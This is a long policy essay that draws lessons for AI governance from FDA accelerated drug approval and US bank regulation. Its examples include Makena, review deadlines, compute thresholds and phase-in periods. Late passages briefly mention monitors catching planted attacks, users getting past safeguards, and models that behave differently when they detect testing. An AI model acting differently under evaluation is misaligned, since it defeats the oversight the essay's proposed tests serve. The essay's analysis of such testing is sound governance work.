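A company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a drug, and normally has to show that the drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. Since 1992 the FDA has also granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces the scheme to the AIDS crisis, when the usual trial standards delayed new treatments for a fatal disease.

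Under accelerated approval, the company first shows that its drug improves a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure of benefit such as the share of cancer patients whose tumors shrink. The FDA must consider the measure reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, after which the FDA either grants full approval or withdraws the drug's approval. The accelerated approval has no expiry date, so unless the FDA acts, the drug stays on sale while the trial is unfinished.

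Early access to new drugs can greatly benefit patients. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examines cancer treatments that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. It estimates that early access gave patients in Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, about 76,000 extra years of life, at an added cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals produced 68% of that gain, while 17% of the patients received drugs for uses that later lost their approval. The case for accelerated approval depends on nobody being able to identify those three in advance.

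### How late the trials run and what they confirm

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2024. The FDA had converted 189 to full approval, 45 had been withdrawn, and 110 were still open. The conversion rate among the 234 resolved cases was therefore 81%. The rate for the open cases will probably be lower, because *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* finds that trials of the more beneficial cancer drugs finish sooner. If all 23 approvals that had been open for more than about five years failed, the rate among resolved cases would drop to 74%.

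Conversion is also weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds. The FDA granted 50 accelerated approvals for diseases other than cancer between 2013 and 2024 and has converted 19 to full approval. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports that ten of those conversions again relied on an indirect measure, seven of them on the same one as before. A second decision based on the same kind of evidence can reveal that the first result was a fluke, but it can't show whether the measure predicts anything patients care about.

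Many of the trials run late. Government auditors found in 2022 that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials had fallen behind their original completion dates, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026. The median delay was under five months, but seven were more than a year late and the longest delay was almost five years. Failed drugs can also stay on sale for a long time. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs* reports that withdrawal took five years on average among 23 cancer treatments approved on trials without a comparison group.

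Cancer drugs seem to be reaching full approval faster. In one analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite, the average time fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Some of the drop may be an artefact. If the analysis grouped drugs by the year of their first approval, a drug first approved in 2022 could enter the average only if its trial had finished quickly.

A trial is much harder to run once the drug is on sale, because patients can get it from their doctors without the risk of receiving a placebo. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA figures for cancer drugs. Conversion to full approval takes three years on average if the trial is already running at approval, and 4.9 years if it starts later. Companies with promising drugs may also start their trials earlier, so the timing probably doesn't explain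 the whole difference.

### Makena

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011 because, in one trial, women who took it had fewer births before 37 weeks. That trial had not shown that their babies were healthier. The confirmatory trial enrolled nearly four times as many women and found neither healthier babies nor fewer premature births.

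| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the confirmatory trial | February 2011 to March 2019 | 8 years 1 month |
| FDA staff decide whether to seek withdrawal | March 2019 to October 2020 | 19 months |
| The company contests the withdrawal | October 2020 to April 2023 | 30 months |

The official dates come from the Federal Register's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023), and the date of the company's announcement of the trial results, 8 March 2019, comes from Pharmacy Times. Makena had brought in more than $1 billion by the time the trial failed (Brennan, 2019, *Makena Withdrawal?*), so its owner had a strong financial reason to use the available procedures. The owner asked for a hearing, and the FDA took ten months to grant it and another 14 months to hold it.

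Makena's owner, Covis, agreed that the second trial had not verified a benefit, and the FDA's outside advisers voted 15–0 to the same effect, according to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023). Covis argued instead that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States, so its result did not cancel that of the first trial. FDA staff looked for a subgroup in which the drug worked and did not find one. The advisers backed withdrawal 14–1, after a 9–7 vote in 2019, according to *More study needed, adcom says in voting for Makena withdrawal* (Serebrov, 2022).

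Fortune (2023) reported that Makena was the first drug the FDA formally forced off the market after approving it on early data. (Avastin lost its approval for breast cancer in 2011, also over its maker's objections, but stayed on sale for other cancers.) The revision lag was just over four years. But women spent twice that long taking the drug before anyone had properly tested its benefit, and a better withdrawal procedure would not have shortened that wait.

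### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval. Companies must now report on their trials about every 180 days instead of every year. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA may also set enrollment targets and milestones, and may use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if a company fails to pursue its trial diligently.

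Witten notes that the new procedure did not apply to Makena, because the FDA had already begun that case. The FDA first used it for Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, and completed the contested withdrawal in seven months. If Makena's contested stage had been that short, the drug would still have been on sale for 26 months after its trial failed, because FDA staff took 19 months to propose withdrawal.

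One case isn't much to judge a procedure by, but most companies never contest a withdrawal. The FDA withdrew six approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since then, usually because the company agreed to the agency's request. Many of these withdrawals began before the reform. A regulator's willingness to ask for a withdrawal seems to matter at least as much as the length of the formal process.

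Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount that Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in children, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, with a difference from placebo of 0.65 points on a 34-point scale. The FDA had clear criteria and this result when it made its second decision, but it used its discretion to give the therapy full approval for children who could walk and to widen its use to those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that the company stop shipments. When parents protested, it allowed treatment to resume for children who could walk. The reform gave the agency more power to act on bad news but did not require it to do so.

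### The European version expires every year

The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation, introduced in 2006, lasts one year. The company must apply for renewal at least six months before it expires and show how it is meeting its obligations to supply further data. On paper this reverses the American default, because the approval lapses unless renewed.

In practice the difference is smaller. The authorisation stays valid while a renewal application is pending, so a slow decision favors the company. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) counted 30 conditional authorisations in its review of the scheme's first ten years. Eleven had become full authorisations, after about four years on average, and regulators had not revoked or suspended any of the 30.

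Translarna, a drug for the same disease as Elevidys, received a conditional authorisation in 2014, valid for one year and renewable. The EMA's scientific committee first advised against renewing it in September 2023. The company asked for a re-examination, and the European Commission sent the advice back for more work before refusing renewal in March 2025. The authorisation had by then lasted more than ten years, including 18 months after the committee first advised against renewal.

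Europe acted faster on Ocaliva, a liver drug that both regulators had provisionally approved in 2016. The European Commission revoked its authorisation in August 2024, although a court briefly suspended the revocation at the company's request. The FDA refused full approval that year but left the drug on the US market, and asked the company to withdraw it only in 2025. The Commission didn't wait for the authorisation to reach its annual expiry, so the case doesn't support expiry dates either. But yearly renewal does set a fixed time when the company has to report and the regulator has to respond.

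From 2014 to 2016, the EMA also piloted a broader approach called adaptive pathways. A company would start with a small group of patients in great need, collect data from ordinary medical use, and ask for wider approval in steps. Patients and the bodies that decide on public payment would join the planning early. The EMA received 62 proposals and chose 18 for detailed discussion.

Courtney Davis and colleagues criticized the idea in the *BMJ* in 2016, arguing that it would lower the standard of evidence for entering the market in exchange for later studies that companies often fail to complete. They also argued that regulators find it hard to remove a drug once patients use it. Germany's institute for assessing treatments also thought the plans for collecting data from ordinary use were too vague. The EMA replied that it was using existing legal routes and had not changed the standard for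 weighing benefits against risks. Makena's long withdrawal, which began in 2020, supports the critics' claim that removing a drug is difficult. The pilot provides little evidence about how patients would fare, because it tested ways of planning a drug's development and never followed the outcomes of a finished program.

### What deadlines do to judgement

Provisional approval works badly when the second decision comes late, but a strict deadline can make regulators decide too hastily. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees, and in return the agency aims to finish most reviews by set dates. The current target for a standard new drug is within ten months of the FDA accepting the application. The FDA can meet that date by approving the drug, refusing it, or asking for more data.

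Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect of drug review deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. After the deadlines took effect, approvals bunched in the two months before each deadline. Compared with drugs approved at any other time, drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a severe safety warning. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

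The researchers attributed the additional problems among drugs approved just before their deadlines to reviewers cutting short the last discussions, when doubts about safety would otherwise have come up. If the cause were instead that difficult drugs take longer to review, there would have been just as many problems among drugs approved soon after their deadlines, which were in the comparison group.

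FDA officials replied in the same journal that they could not reproduce the result from the agency's own records, and pointed to errors in the data. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the errors and maintained their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter published a larger analysis with other co-authors, which again found that approvals bunched just before the deadline and that those approvals had more safety problems. The bunching is well established. Its link to safety problems is plausible and has survived one serious challenge, but the original estimates of how large the effect is deserve little trust.

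This suggests that AI commitments with a review date should also give reviewers a safe option if they are not ready to decide by then. For example, in the voluntary 30-day review under the US executive order of June 2026, testers with an unresolved concern on day 29 need an alternative to staying silent, such as publishing the concern or asking for a short extension.

### Renewing the drug fees every five years

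The law that created these deadlines, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets the agency's goals for the next period. The public comments on it, and Congress then passes a new law. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade group, says that each renewal has refined the goals and that the system has nearly eliminated the delay in bringing new drugs to American patients.

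Congress has renewed the act six times, and the current version ends on 30 September 2027. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the FDA published its proposed letter for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 in August 2026, with a public meeting set for September and comments due by 16 October. The FDA is expected to send its final recommendations to Congress in January 2027. RAPS reports that the goals for reviewing new drugs would stay the same. The proposal adds a discretionary, one-time extension of a review's goal date, which could relieve some of the pressure Carpenter's team described.

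This is a much better record than that of CISA 2015, which also had broad support. Preparation is part of the reason. The FDA held its first public meeting on the current round in July 2025, more than two years before the deadline (FDA, *PDUFA VIII*). A lapse would also visibly hurt nearly everyone. According to RAPS, about half of the FDA's budget comes from various fees. Companies with drugs awaiting review need the staff those fees pay for.

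The choice of what expires matters even more. If Congress missed the deadline, the FDA would lose money and reviews would slow down, but companies would still have to prove that their drugs are safe and effective, because that duty is permanent. Only the funding and the goals come up for renewal. A drafter of an AI law could do the same, with a permanent duty to test and a temporary agreement on fees, staffing and how quickly the regulator must respond.

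One drawback of the arrangement is that companies negotiate every five years with the agency that regulates them, and their main interest is speed. Congress also treats the renewal as a bill that must pass, so others try to attach their own proposals. In 2022 legislators dropped the accelerated approval reform from the fee law to get the renewal through on time, then passed the reform separately three months later. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) predicts that the White House or Congress will be tempted to use the current round as a bargaining chip.

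### Approving changes before they happen

Makers of medical devices that use AI, unlike most drug makers, want to keep changing their products. FDA rules are designed for devices that stay largely the same after approval, and a significant change usually needs a new application. In 2022 Congress authorized an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer sets out in its first application which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

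The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, retrained it under a plan that the FDA had approved with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the old one for detecting the disease and avoiding false alarms. The maker also had to test it on patients whose data had not been used in the retraining, and to check that it performed no worse than the old version in particular groups of patients.

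Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers could not say why. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and makers of innovative AI often can't foresee theirs. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this problem in a European context.

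That limit would be severe for frontier models, whose developers regularly discover new abilities after training. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) found no sign that the FDA had authorized any device based on generative AI by June 2026, although the agency has authorized about 1,450 AI devices in all. The EU AI Act contains a similar exemption for planned changes to high-risk systems, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

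Approving changes in advance may work better for capability tests than for models. A developer can foresee that a test will become too easy, even if it can't foresee what its next model will do. It could get advance approval to replace the test once models score above a stated level, as long as the new test meets stated standards. METR's task set became too easy for the best models about three months after its release, so developers would often need to replace tests.

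### What AI oversight has and lacks

Drug regulators can make early approval conditional on a further trial, and revisit the approval afterward, because a company can't sell the drug without their permission. AI companies don't need government approval to release a frontier model. Developers who promise further evidence after release are in the same position as Makena's maker before anyone could take the drug off the market. They are already making sales and have little to lose if the evidence is late.

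AI oversight also has few outcomes to measure. A drug trial can count premature births, but nobody can ethically run the corresponding trial for an engineered pandemic. Evidence about the worst dangers will therefore always be indirect, and Makena shows that a sensible indirect measure can mislead. Confirmatory trials take three or four years, which is reasonable for a drug that stays in use for decades but too long for a model that may be obsolete within a year. Anthropic ran into this problem when its laboratory trial fell behind its own models. For less extreme harms, developers can measure within weeks how often users get past a safeguard or how many planted attacks a monitor catches, and a provisional release could depend on those figures.

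AI models are in some ways easier to withdraw than drugs. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in minutes, while pharmacies may hold stocks of a withdrawn drug. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. California's SB 53 relies on fines, and the FRONTIER Act's power of suspension is only a proposal. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, neither the developer nor a regulator can fully withdraw it, because copies will remain in use. Users may also resist withdrawal. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, complaints led the company to restore it for paying customers within days. In that case, no regulator had claimed that the replacement was needed for safety.

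The FDA also limits accelerated approval to serious conditions with few treatments, where patients who wait may die. AI proposals often leave out this limit. Releasing an AI model a few months earlier usually offers no comparable benefit, and a catastrophe during the provisional period could not be undone. A provisional release makes sense for a model whose likely harms are gradual and visible, but if a model might help someone make a biological weapon, developers need the evidence before release and have to start the trial that supplies it while the model is still in training.

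## What bank regulation shows about thresholds and phase-in periods

If a trial begins while a model is still in training, there must be a rule that determines in advance which models need a trial. AI laws mostly use a compute threshold for this. Bank regulators have used numerical thresholds for more than fifty years. In that time, some thresholds have become badly outdated, and one bank grew past a threshold before the rules it triggered took effect.

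### The $10,000 cash report

In the United States, a bank must file a report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. In 1970 Congress asked for reports that investigators would find highly useful, but let the Treasury set the threshold. The Treasury chose $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023.

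Adjusted for inflation, the original threshold would be roughly $80,000 in late 2026. Gayed (2026), in *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule*, calculates that $3,000 is now worth $1,359 in 1995 money. Since prices about doubled between 1995 and 2023, this implies that they have risen by about another 10% since then. In real terms, the rule now applies to transactions an eighth as large as those the Treasury had in mind, although nobody decided to tighten it.

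Banks, casinos and other businesses filed 12.9 million of these reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. The increase came partly from inflation and partly from software that became better at adding up a customer's smaller transactions. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would still have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014, and raising it to $20,000 would have cut them by 65% in 2023.

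Investigators never look at most of the reports. In 2023, law enforcement agencies opened fewer than 3% of those filed over the previous ten years. But GAO found that agencies looked at more reports on amounts of $20,000 or less than on larger amounts, because there are so many of the smaller ones. Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would therefore remove nearly two thirds of the reports, but probably also more than half of those that investigators use.

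The cost is uncertain too. Published estimates from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, work out at about $3.40 per report, or $71 million a year. Several banks and credit unions told the auditors that the true cost was between $10 and $81 per report, which would mean $209 million to $1.7 billion a year. They would gain from a higher threshold, so their figures deserve some caution.

In GAO's survey, an estimated 76% of police agencies thought a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime. IRS criminal investigators searched the cash reports an average of 866,178 times a year from 2023 to 2025, according to the agency's *BSA Impact on Combating Crime* (2026). The IRS also cites a 98% conviction rate in cases that used bank filings, but those filings include reports of suspicious activity, which its staff search more than twice as often as the cash reports.

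FinCEN studied a higher threshold in 2004 and asked users of the reports for their views in 2019, but left the threshold unchanged both times. Congress then gave the Treasury until January 2022 to report on whether to adjust it. According to GAO, FinCEN was still doing the analysis in June 2025, almost three and a half years after the deadline. The only consequence of the delay was that the old threshold stayed in force.

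In October 2025 Republican senators proposed a reporting threshold of $30,000, which the Treasury would adjust for inflation every five years, according to MLex's *US Senate Republicans propose raising Bank Secrecy Act reporting thresholds* (2025). congress.wiki's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025) shows no progress on the bill since the day it was introduced. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering, but has not adopted, higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank has known a customer.

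The recent changes that did take effect lowered the threshold in particular places. FinCEN cut it to $200 in some counties along the Mexican border, according to *Treasury Lowers Cash Reporting Threshold to $200 for Southwest Border Counties* (Mills, 2025). In September 2026, FinCEN was requiring certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026).

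### A bank that outgrew its phase-in

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to meet stricter standards for capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly). These banks also had to undergo stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession.

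In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in assets but allowed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep applying the standards to banks with more than $100 billion. The Fed then exempted those banks from several of the standards, as the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* explains.

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors. As venture capital boomed, the assets of the bank's parent company grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

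Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its review of the failure, published on 28 April (Federal Reserve, 2023). The review's chapter on regulation compares the rules the bank faced with those it would have faced if Congress and the Fed had kept the earlier rules.

| Requirement | Under the earlier rules | Under the actual rules |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
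| First stress test by the Fed | 2020, then every year | 2024, then every two years |
| Stress tests by the bank itself | Every year, with another at mid-year | None after 2018 |
| Capital must reflect losses on bonds available for sale | From 2021 | No |
| Liquid assets to cover 30 days of outflows under stress | In full | A 70% version, from the last quarter of 2023 |
| Internal liquidity test | Monthly | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |

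The Fed's first stress test was due so late because of three successive delays. The Fed measured a bank's size as an average over four quarters, so that small changes would not keep moving banks between categories. For a steadily growing bank, this average roughly equals its size four and a half months earlier. The parent company had $116 billion in assets at the end of 2020, but its average passed $100 billion only in 2021. The rules then gave it until the start of the second calendar year afterwards, which was 2023. Finally, the Fed tested banks of this size only in even-numbered years, so the first test was due in 2024.

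Each delay has a sensible purpose, but whoever wrote them probably had a slowly growing bank in mind. This bank was already twice the threshold size by the end of 2021.

### How much the 2018 change mattered

The Federal Reserve's reviewers concluded that the changes had weakened the rules for a bank like this one. Their best evidence is that in every month from March 2022 to February 2023, the bank would have failed the full 30-day liquidity requirement but passed the 70% version. By February 2023 it was about $14 billion short of the full requirement.

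That result depends on a second threshold, $10 billion in foreign exposure. According to bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*, most banks with more than $50 billion also faced a requirement of only about 70% before 2019. Silicon Valley Bank would have faced the full requirement because it passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020. The reviewers concede that under the earlier rules, the bank might have kept its foreign exposure below that level to avoid the full requirement.

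An extra $14 billion would also have covered only a third of what depositors withdrew on 9 March. Counting the losses on bonds available for sale would have lowered the bank's main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the 7% it needed to pay dividends freely. The earlier rules would probably have helped more by exposing the problem sooner than by making the bank strong enough to survive the run.

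Critics of the review blame other causes. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, emphasizes inflation and the Fed's interest-rate increases instead of the 2018 reform. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* sets out the argument that supervisors should have caught the bank's problems under the ordinary standards for all banks. This argument is persuasive because the bank was already required to hold enough liquid assets to pass its own internal test, and it did not. The review itself found that supervisors who identified weaknesses did too little to get them fixed.

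The change in the threshold therefore looks like a contributing cause, with poor management and slow supervision at least as important. It was also defensible in 2018. Coffee (2018), a law professor at Columbia, wrote in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* that $50 billion had probably been too low and that $250 billion might be too high. He pointed out that Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the 2008 crisis, had been between those two sizes, and he thought stress tests might have exposed it earlier. A bank in the same range failed less than five years after the paper was published.

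The 2018 law, which required distinctions between large banks, had support from both parties. Guynn (2024) reminded a House committee of this support when testifying against regulators' plans to remove most of those distinctions.

### Stress tests that assumed falling interest rates

Earlier stress tests by the Fed might not have revealed the danger. The Fed modeled its severe scenarios on a deep recession, in which a central bank normally cuts interest rates. In the scenario it published in February 2022, short-term rates stayed near zero and the yield on ten-year government bonds fell to 0.75%. The Fed actually raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5% by February 2023, and the ten-year yield passed 4%.

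Because of this difference, a bank heavily invested in long-term bonds would have looked stronger in the Fed's recession scenario than in its own accounts. The percentage change in a bond portfolio's value is roughly −D × Δr, where D is its duration (its sensitivity to interest rates, measured in years) and Δr is the change in rates in percentage points. If a $100 billion portfolio has a duration of six years, a fall of one percentage point adds about $6 billion to its value, while a rise of three points removes about $18 billion.

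The Fed had tested banks against rising rates in 2015, when it paired its severe scenario with a milder "adverse" one in which inflation pushed rates up quickly. The 2018 law reduced the number of required scenarios from three to two, and the Fed dropped the adverse one. In February 2023 it added an experimental shock with higher inflation and rates, but only for the trading portfolios of the largest banks. The severe scenario it published that month again had rates falling to near zero.

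The bank's own tests might have been more useful. The earlier rules would have required it to design scenarios around its particular weaknesses, and its many long-term bonds made it obviously vulnerable to rising interest rates. But given how its managers ran the bank, they probably would not have chosen to test for that.

AI developers face the same problem when they choose capability tests. A test designed around the most recently identified danger can give a reassuring result while a model becomes dangerous in another way. At least one test in each round should therefore use an assumption that contradicts the developer's current expectations, such as that the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

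Recent banking proposals put more weight on stability. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the Fed proposed in 2025 to publish each year's scenarios for comment by 15 October of the year before, and to average a bank's results over two years. Outside comments may reveal a missing scenario. But under a two-year average, a bank whose measured losses rise by two percentage points in one year has to add capital for only one point at first. Early publication also gives banks time to prepare specifically for the published scenarios.

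### A capital rule designed to move

The countercyclical capital buffer is a requirement that regulators are supposed to adjust as conditions change. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced it after the 2008 crisis. When lending grows dangerously fast, a country's regulator can make banks hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier loans count for more). In a crisis, the regulator lifts the requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

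The committee supplied a formula as a starting point. Let G be the gap, in percentage points, between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and the long-run trend of that ratio. The suggested buffer is zero if G is below 2 and 2.5% if G is above 10. Between those points it is

b = 2.5 × (G − 2)/8.

A gap of six points gives a buffer of 1.25%, so a bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets would hold an extra $1.25 billion. Regulators may depart from the formula, but they must explain their decisions.

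Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the countercyclical capital buffer, because raising capital takes time and a sudden demand could make them cut lending, but a reduction takes effect at once. The Bank of England cut the UK buffer from 1% to zero on 11 March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain. In December 2021 it announced a return to 1%, which took effect a year later.

The countercyclical capital buffer works only if a regulator is willing to raise it in good times, when few people see a need. The Fed adopted its version in 2016 but never set it above zero before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Fed's review of the failure lists the buffer among the rules that the 2019 changes lifted for the bank, but a buffer of zero would not have required any extra capital.

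AI safety requirements should often take effect quickly and be lifted slowly, the reverse of the timing for bank buffers. A bank needs relief quickly in a crisis, and the danger that calls for a higher buffer usually builds up over years. A dangerous AI capability may appear within one model generation, while a developer that waits a few months for relief from an unnecessary safeguard usually loses only money. A duty such as reporting incidents or restricting access to a model can therefore start immediately after a bad test result, and should end only after notice and a fresh assessment. Developers still need some notice of a stricter rule if they have to build something to comply with it.

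### Whether crisis laws should expire

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that financial laws written during a crisis should have an expiry date. She says legislators must be seen to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt proposals that were already available, often designed for other problems. Dodd-Frank is 848 pages long, compared with 37 for the main banking law of 1933, and required 400 new regulations. Agencies had missed 104 of its deadlines by its first anniversary.

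Mistakes would matter less if Congress corrected them quickly. Romano notes that it took eight years to exempt just the smallest companies from an expensive audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and decades to repeal the separation of ordinary and investment banking. According to The Regulatory Review, she wants each law to be evaluated after five or six years against criteria stated in the law itself. She also wants regulators to be able to grant exemptions and run small experiments. She does not think regulators can simply rely on the industry's better knowledge. Basel II, an international agreement, let banks use their own risk ratings to set their capital, and it failed badly in 2008.

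Coffee (2012) accepts that crisis laws contain errors but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, he argues that investors are numerous and badly organized, while the financial industry is compact and well funded, so only a crash angers the public enough to overcome the industry's resistance. Once attention fades, regulators write weak rules and enforce them mildly, and legislators then remove parts of the law. He calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". On this view, an expiry date five years after a crisis would force a vote just when the industry had regained its advantage.

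Romano and Coffee both cite Sarbanes-Oxley. Romano argues that the eight-year wait shows that bad rules last too long. Coffee points out that regulators had already relaxed the audit requirement in 2006, and takes this as evidence that the industry gets real mistakes corrected even when a rule has no expiry date.

Romano (2024) found that financial crises are associated with legislation and that crisis laws differ significantly from other laws in regulatory impact. This supports the part of the argument on which they agree, but it does not show that the crisis laws were worse or that a later Congress would have improved them.

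Dodd-Frank's history mostly supports Coffee's view. The act required regulators to limit bankers' pay when it encouraged dangerous risks. They proposed rules in 2011 and drafted new ones in 2016, but by 2018 they had adopted neither. The $50 billion threshold lasted eight years. If the act had expired after five or six years, renewal would have required agreement between a Republican Congress and a Democratic president. A deadlock could have ended the whole system, whereas the 2018 reform kept most of it.

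The cash threshold fits Coffee's account less well. Many banks want it raised but have not succeeded, despite their money and organization. The police and tax investigators who oppose them are organized too, use the reports for free and work inside the government. An AI reporting rule may last longer if some agency uses the reports in its daily work and would object to losing them.

Coffee also observed in 2018 that Europe had been slower both to pass reforms and to undo them, because no single election changes who controls the European Union. The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules suggests that this protection is limited, at least for rules that have not yet taken effect.

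US banking law requires regulators to review their rules regularly instead of giving the rules an expiry date. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* explains that regulators must look every ten years for requirements that are outdated or unnecessary. This review is one-sided because regulators don't have to look for risks the rules have missed. They seldom go further on their own. GAO's *Financial Services Regulations* found that they had conducted few reviews of how their existing rules had worked.

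### Which lessons carry over to AI thresholds

The largest difference between cash and compute thresholds is how quickly they go out of date. Inflation took 54 years to erode the cash threshold eightfold. Frontier training compute, growing fivefold a year, increases eightfold in less than 16 months. If prices keep rising at their average rate since 1972, adjusting the cash threshold every five years would never leave it more than about a fifth out of date. In five years, training compute would grow more than 3,000-fold.

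Automatic adjustment is also harder to design for AI. Legislators can tie a cash threshold to an official price index, but no agency publishes an index of how much compute a given danger requires. They could tie a compute threshold to the largest training run instead, but as calculated earlier, the threshold would then stop covering known dangers.

Banking's experience with evasion is more directly useful. Some customers split their deposits to stay under $10,000 and avoid a report, which is a crime. In 1987, 15 years after the reporting threshold took effect, the Treasury required banks to add together a customer's transactions over a day. In 2023 FinCEN counted more than 500,000 reports of suspected splitting. A developer could similarly stay under a compute threshold by dividing training into several runs or building on an existing model. California's SB 53 addresses part of this by counting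 the compute used in later fine-tuning. Any compute threshold needs such a rule from the start.

The most useful lesson is that a company can keep growing past a threshold during the phase-in period. If it grows by a factor of g a year and has P years to comply after crossing the threshold, it will be g^P times the size of the threshold when the rules take effect. A developer whose training runs grow fivefold a year would reach 25 times the threshold by the end of a two-year phase-in. Unlike banks, which cannot choose next year's deposits, developers plan their largest training runs months ahead, so duties that need little preparation can apply before a run begins. President Biden's executive order did this by covering companies that were only planning a model above its threshold.

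For safeguards that take longer to build, a law can set a lower warning threshold at which preparation must start. If the main threshold is T, the warning threshold should be T/g^P, where g is the annual growth factor and P is the number of years of preparation. With a main threshold of 10^26 operations, fivefold annual growth and two years of preparation, the warning threshold is 4 × 10^24 operations. Many developers who cross it will never reach the main threshold, so it should require only a plan for building the safeguards. The expensive work should start once a developer commits to a larger run.

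## Dividing a commitment into fixed and revisable parts

The warning threshold of 4 × 10^24 operations assumes that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. If growth speeds up or slows down, someone has to change the number, but the duty to have safeguards ready can stay as it is. A drafter can put the threshold and the duty in one document and give each its own time horizon.

Such a document combines a lasting duty with adjustable numbers. The duty describes the harm that developers must prevent. The numbers, such as compute thresholds and pass marks for tests, determine who has the duty and whether they have met it. Scheduled reviews require someone to check the numbers, event triggers require someone to act between reviews, and a default determines what happens if nobody acts. The lasting part should contain whatever companies need years to prepare for, such as the containment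 system in the earlier example. The developer building that system cares much less whether the compute threshold is 10^26 or 2 × 10^26 operations.

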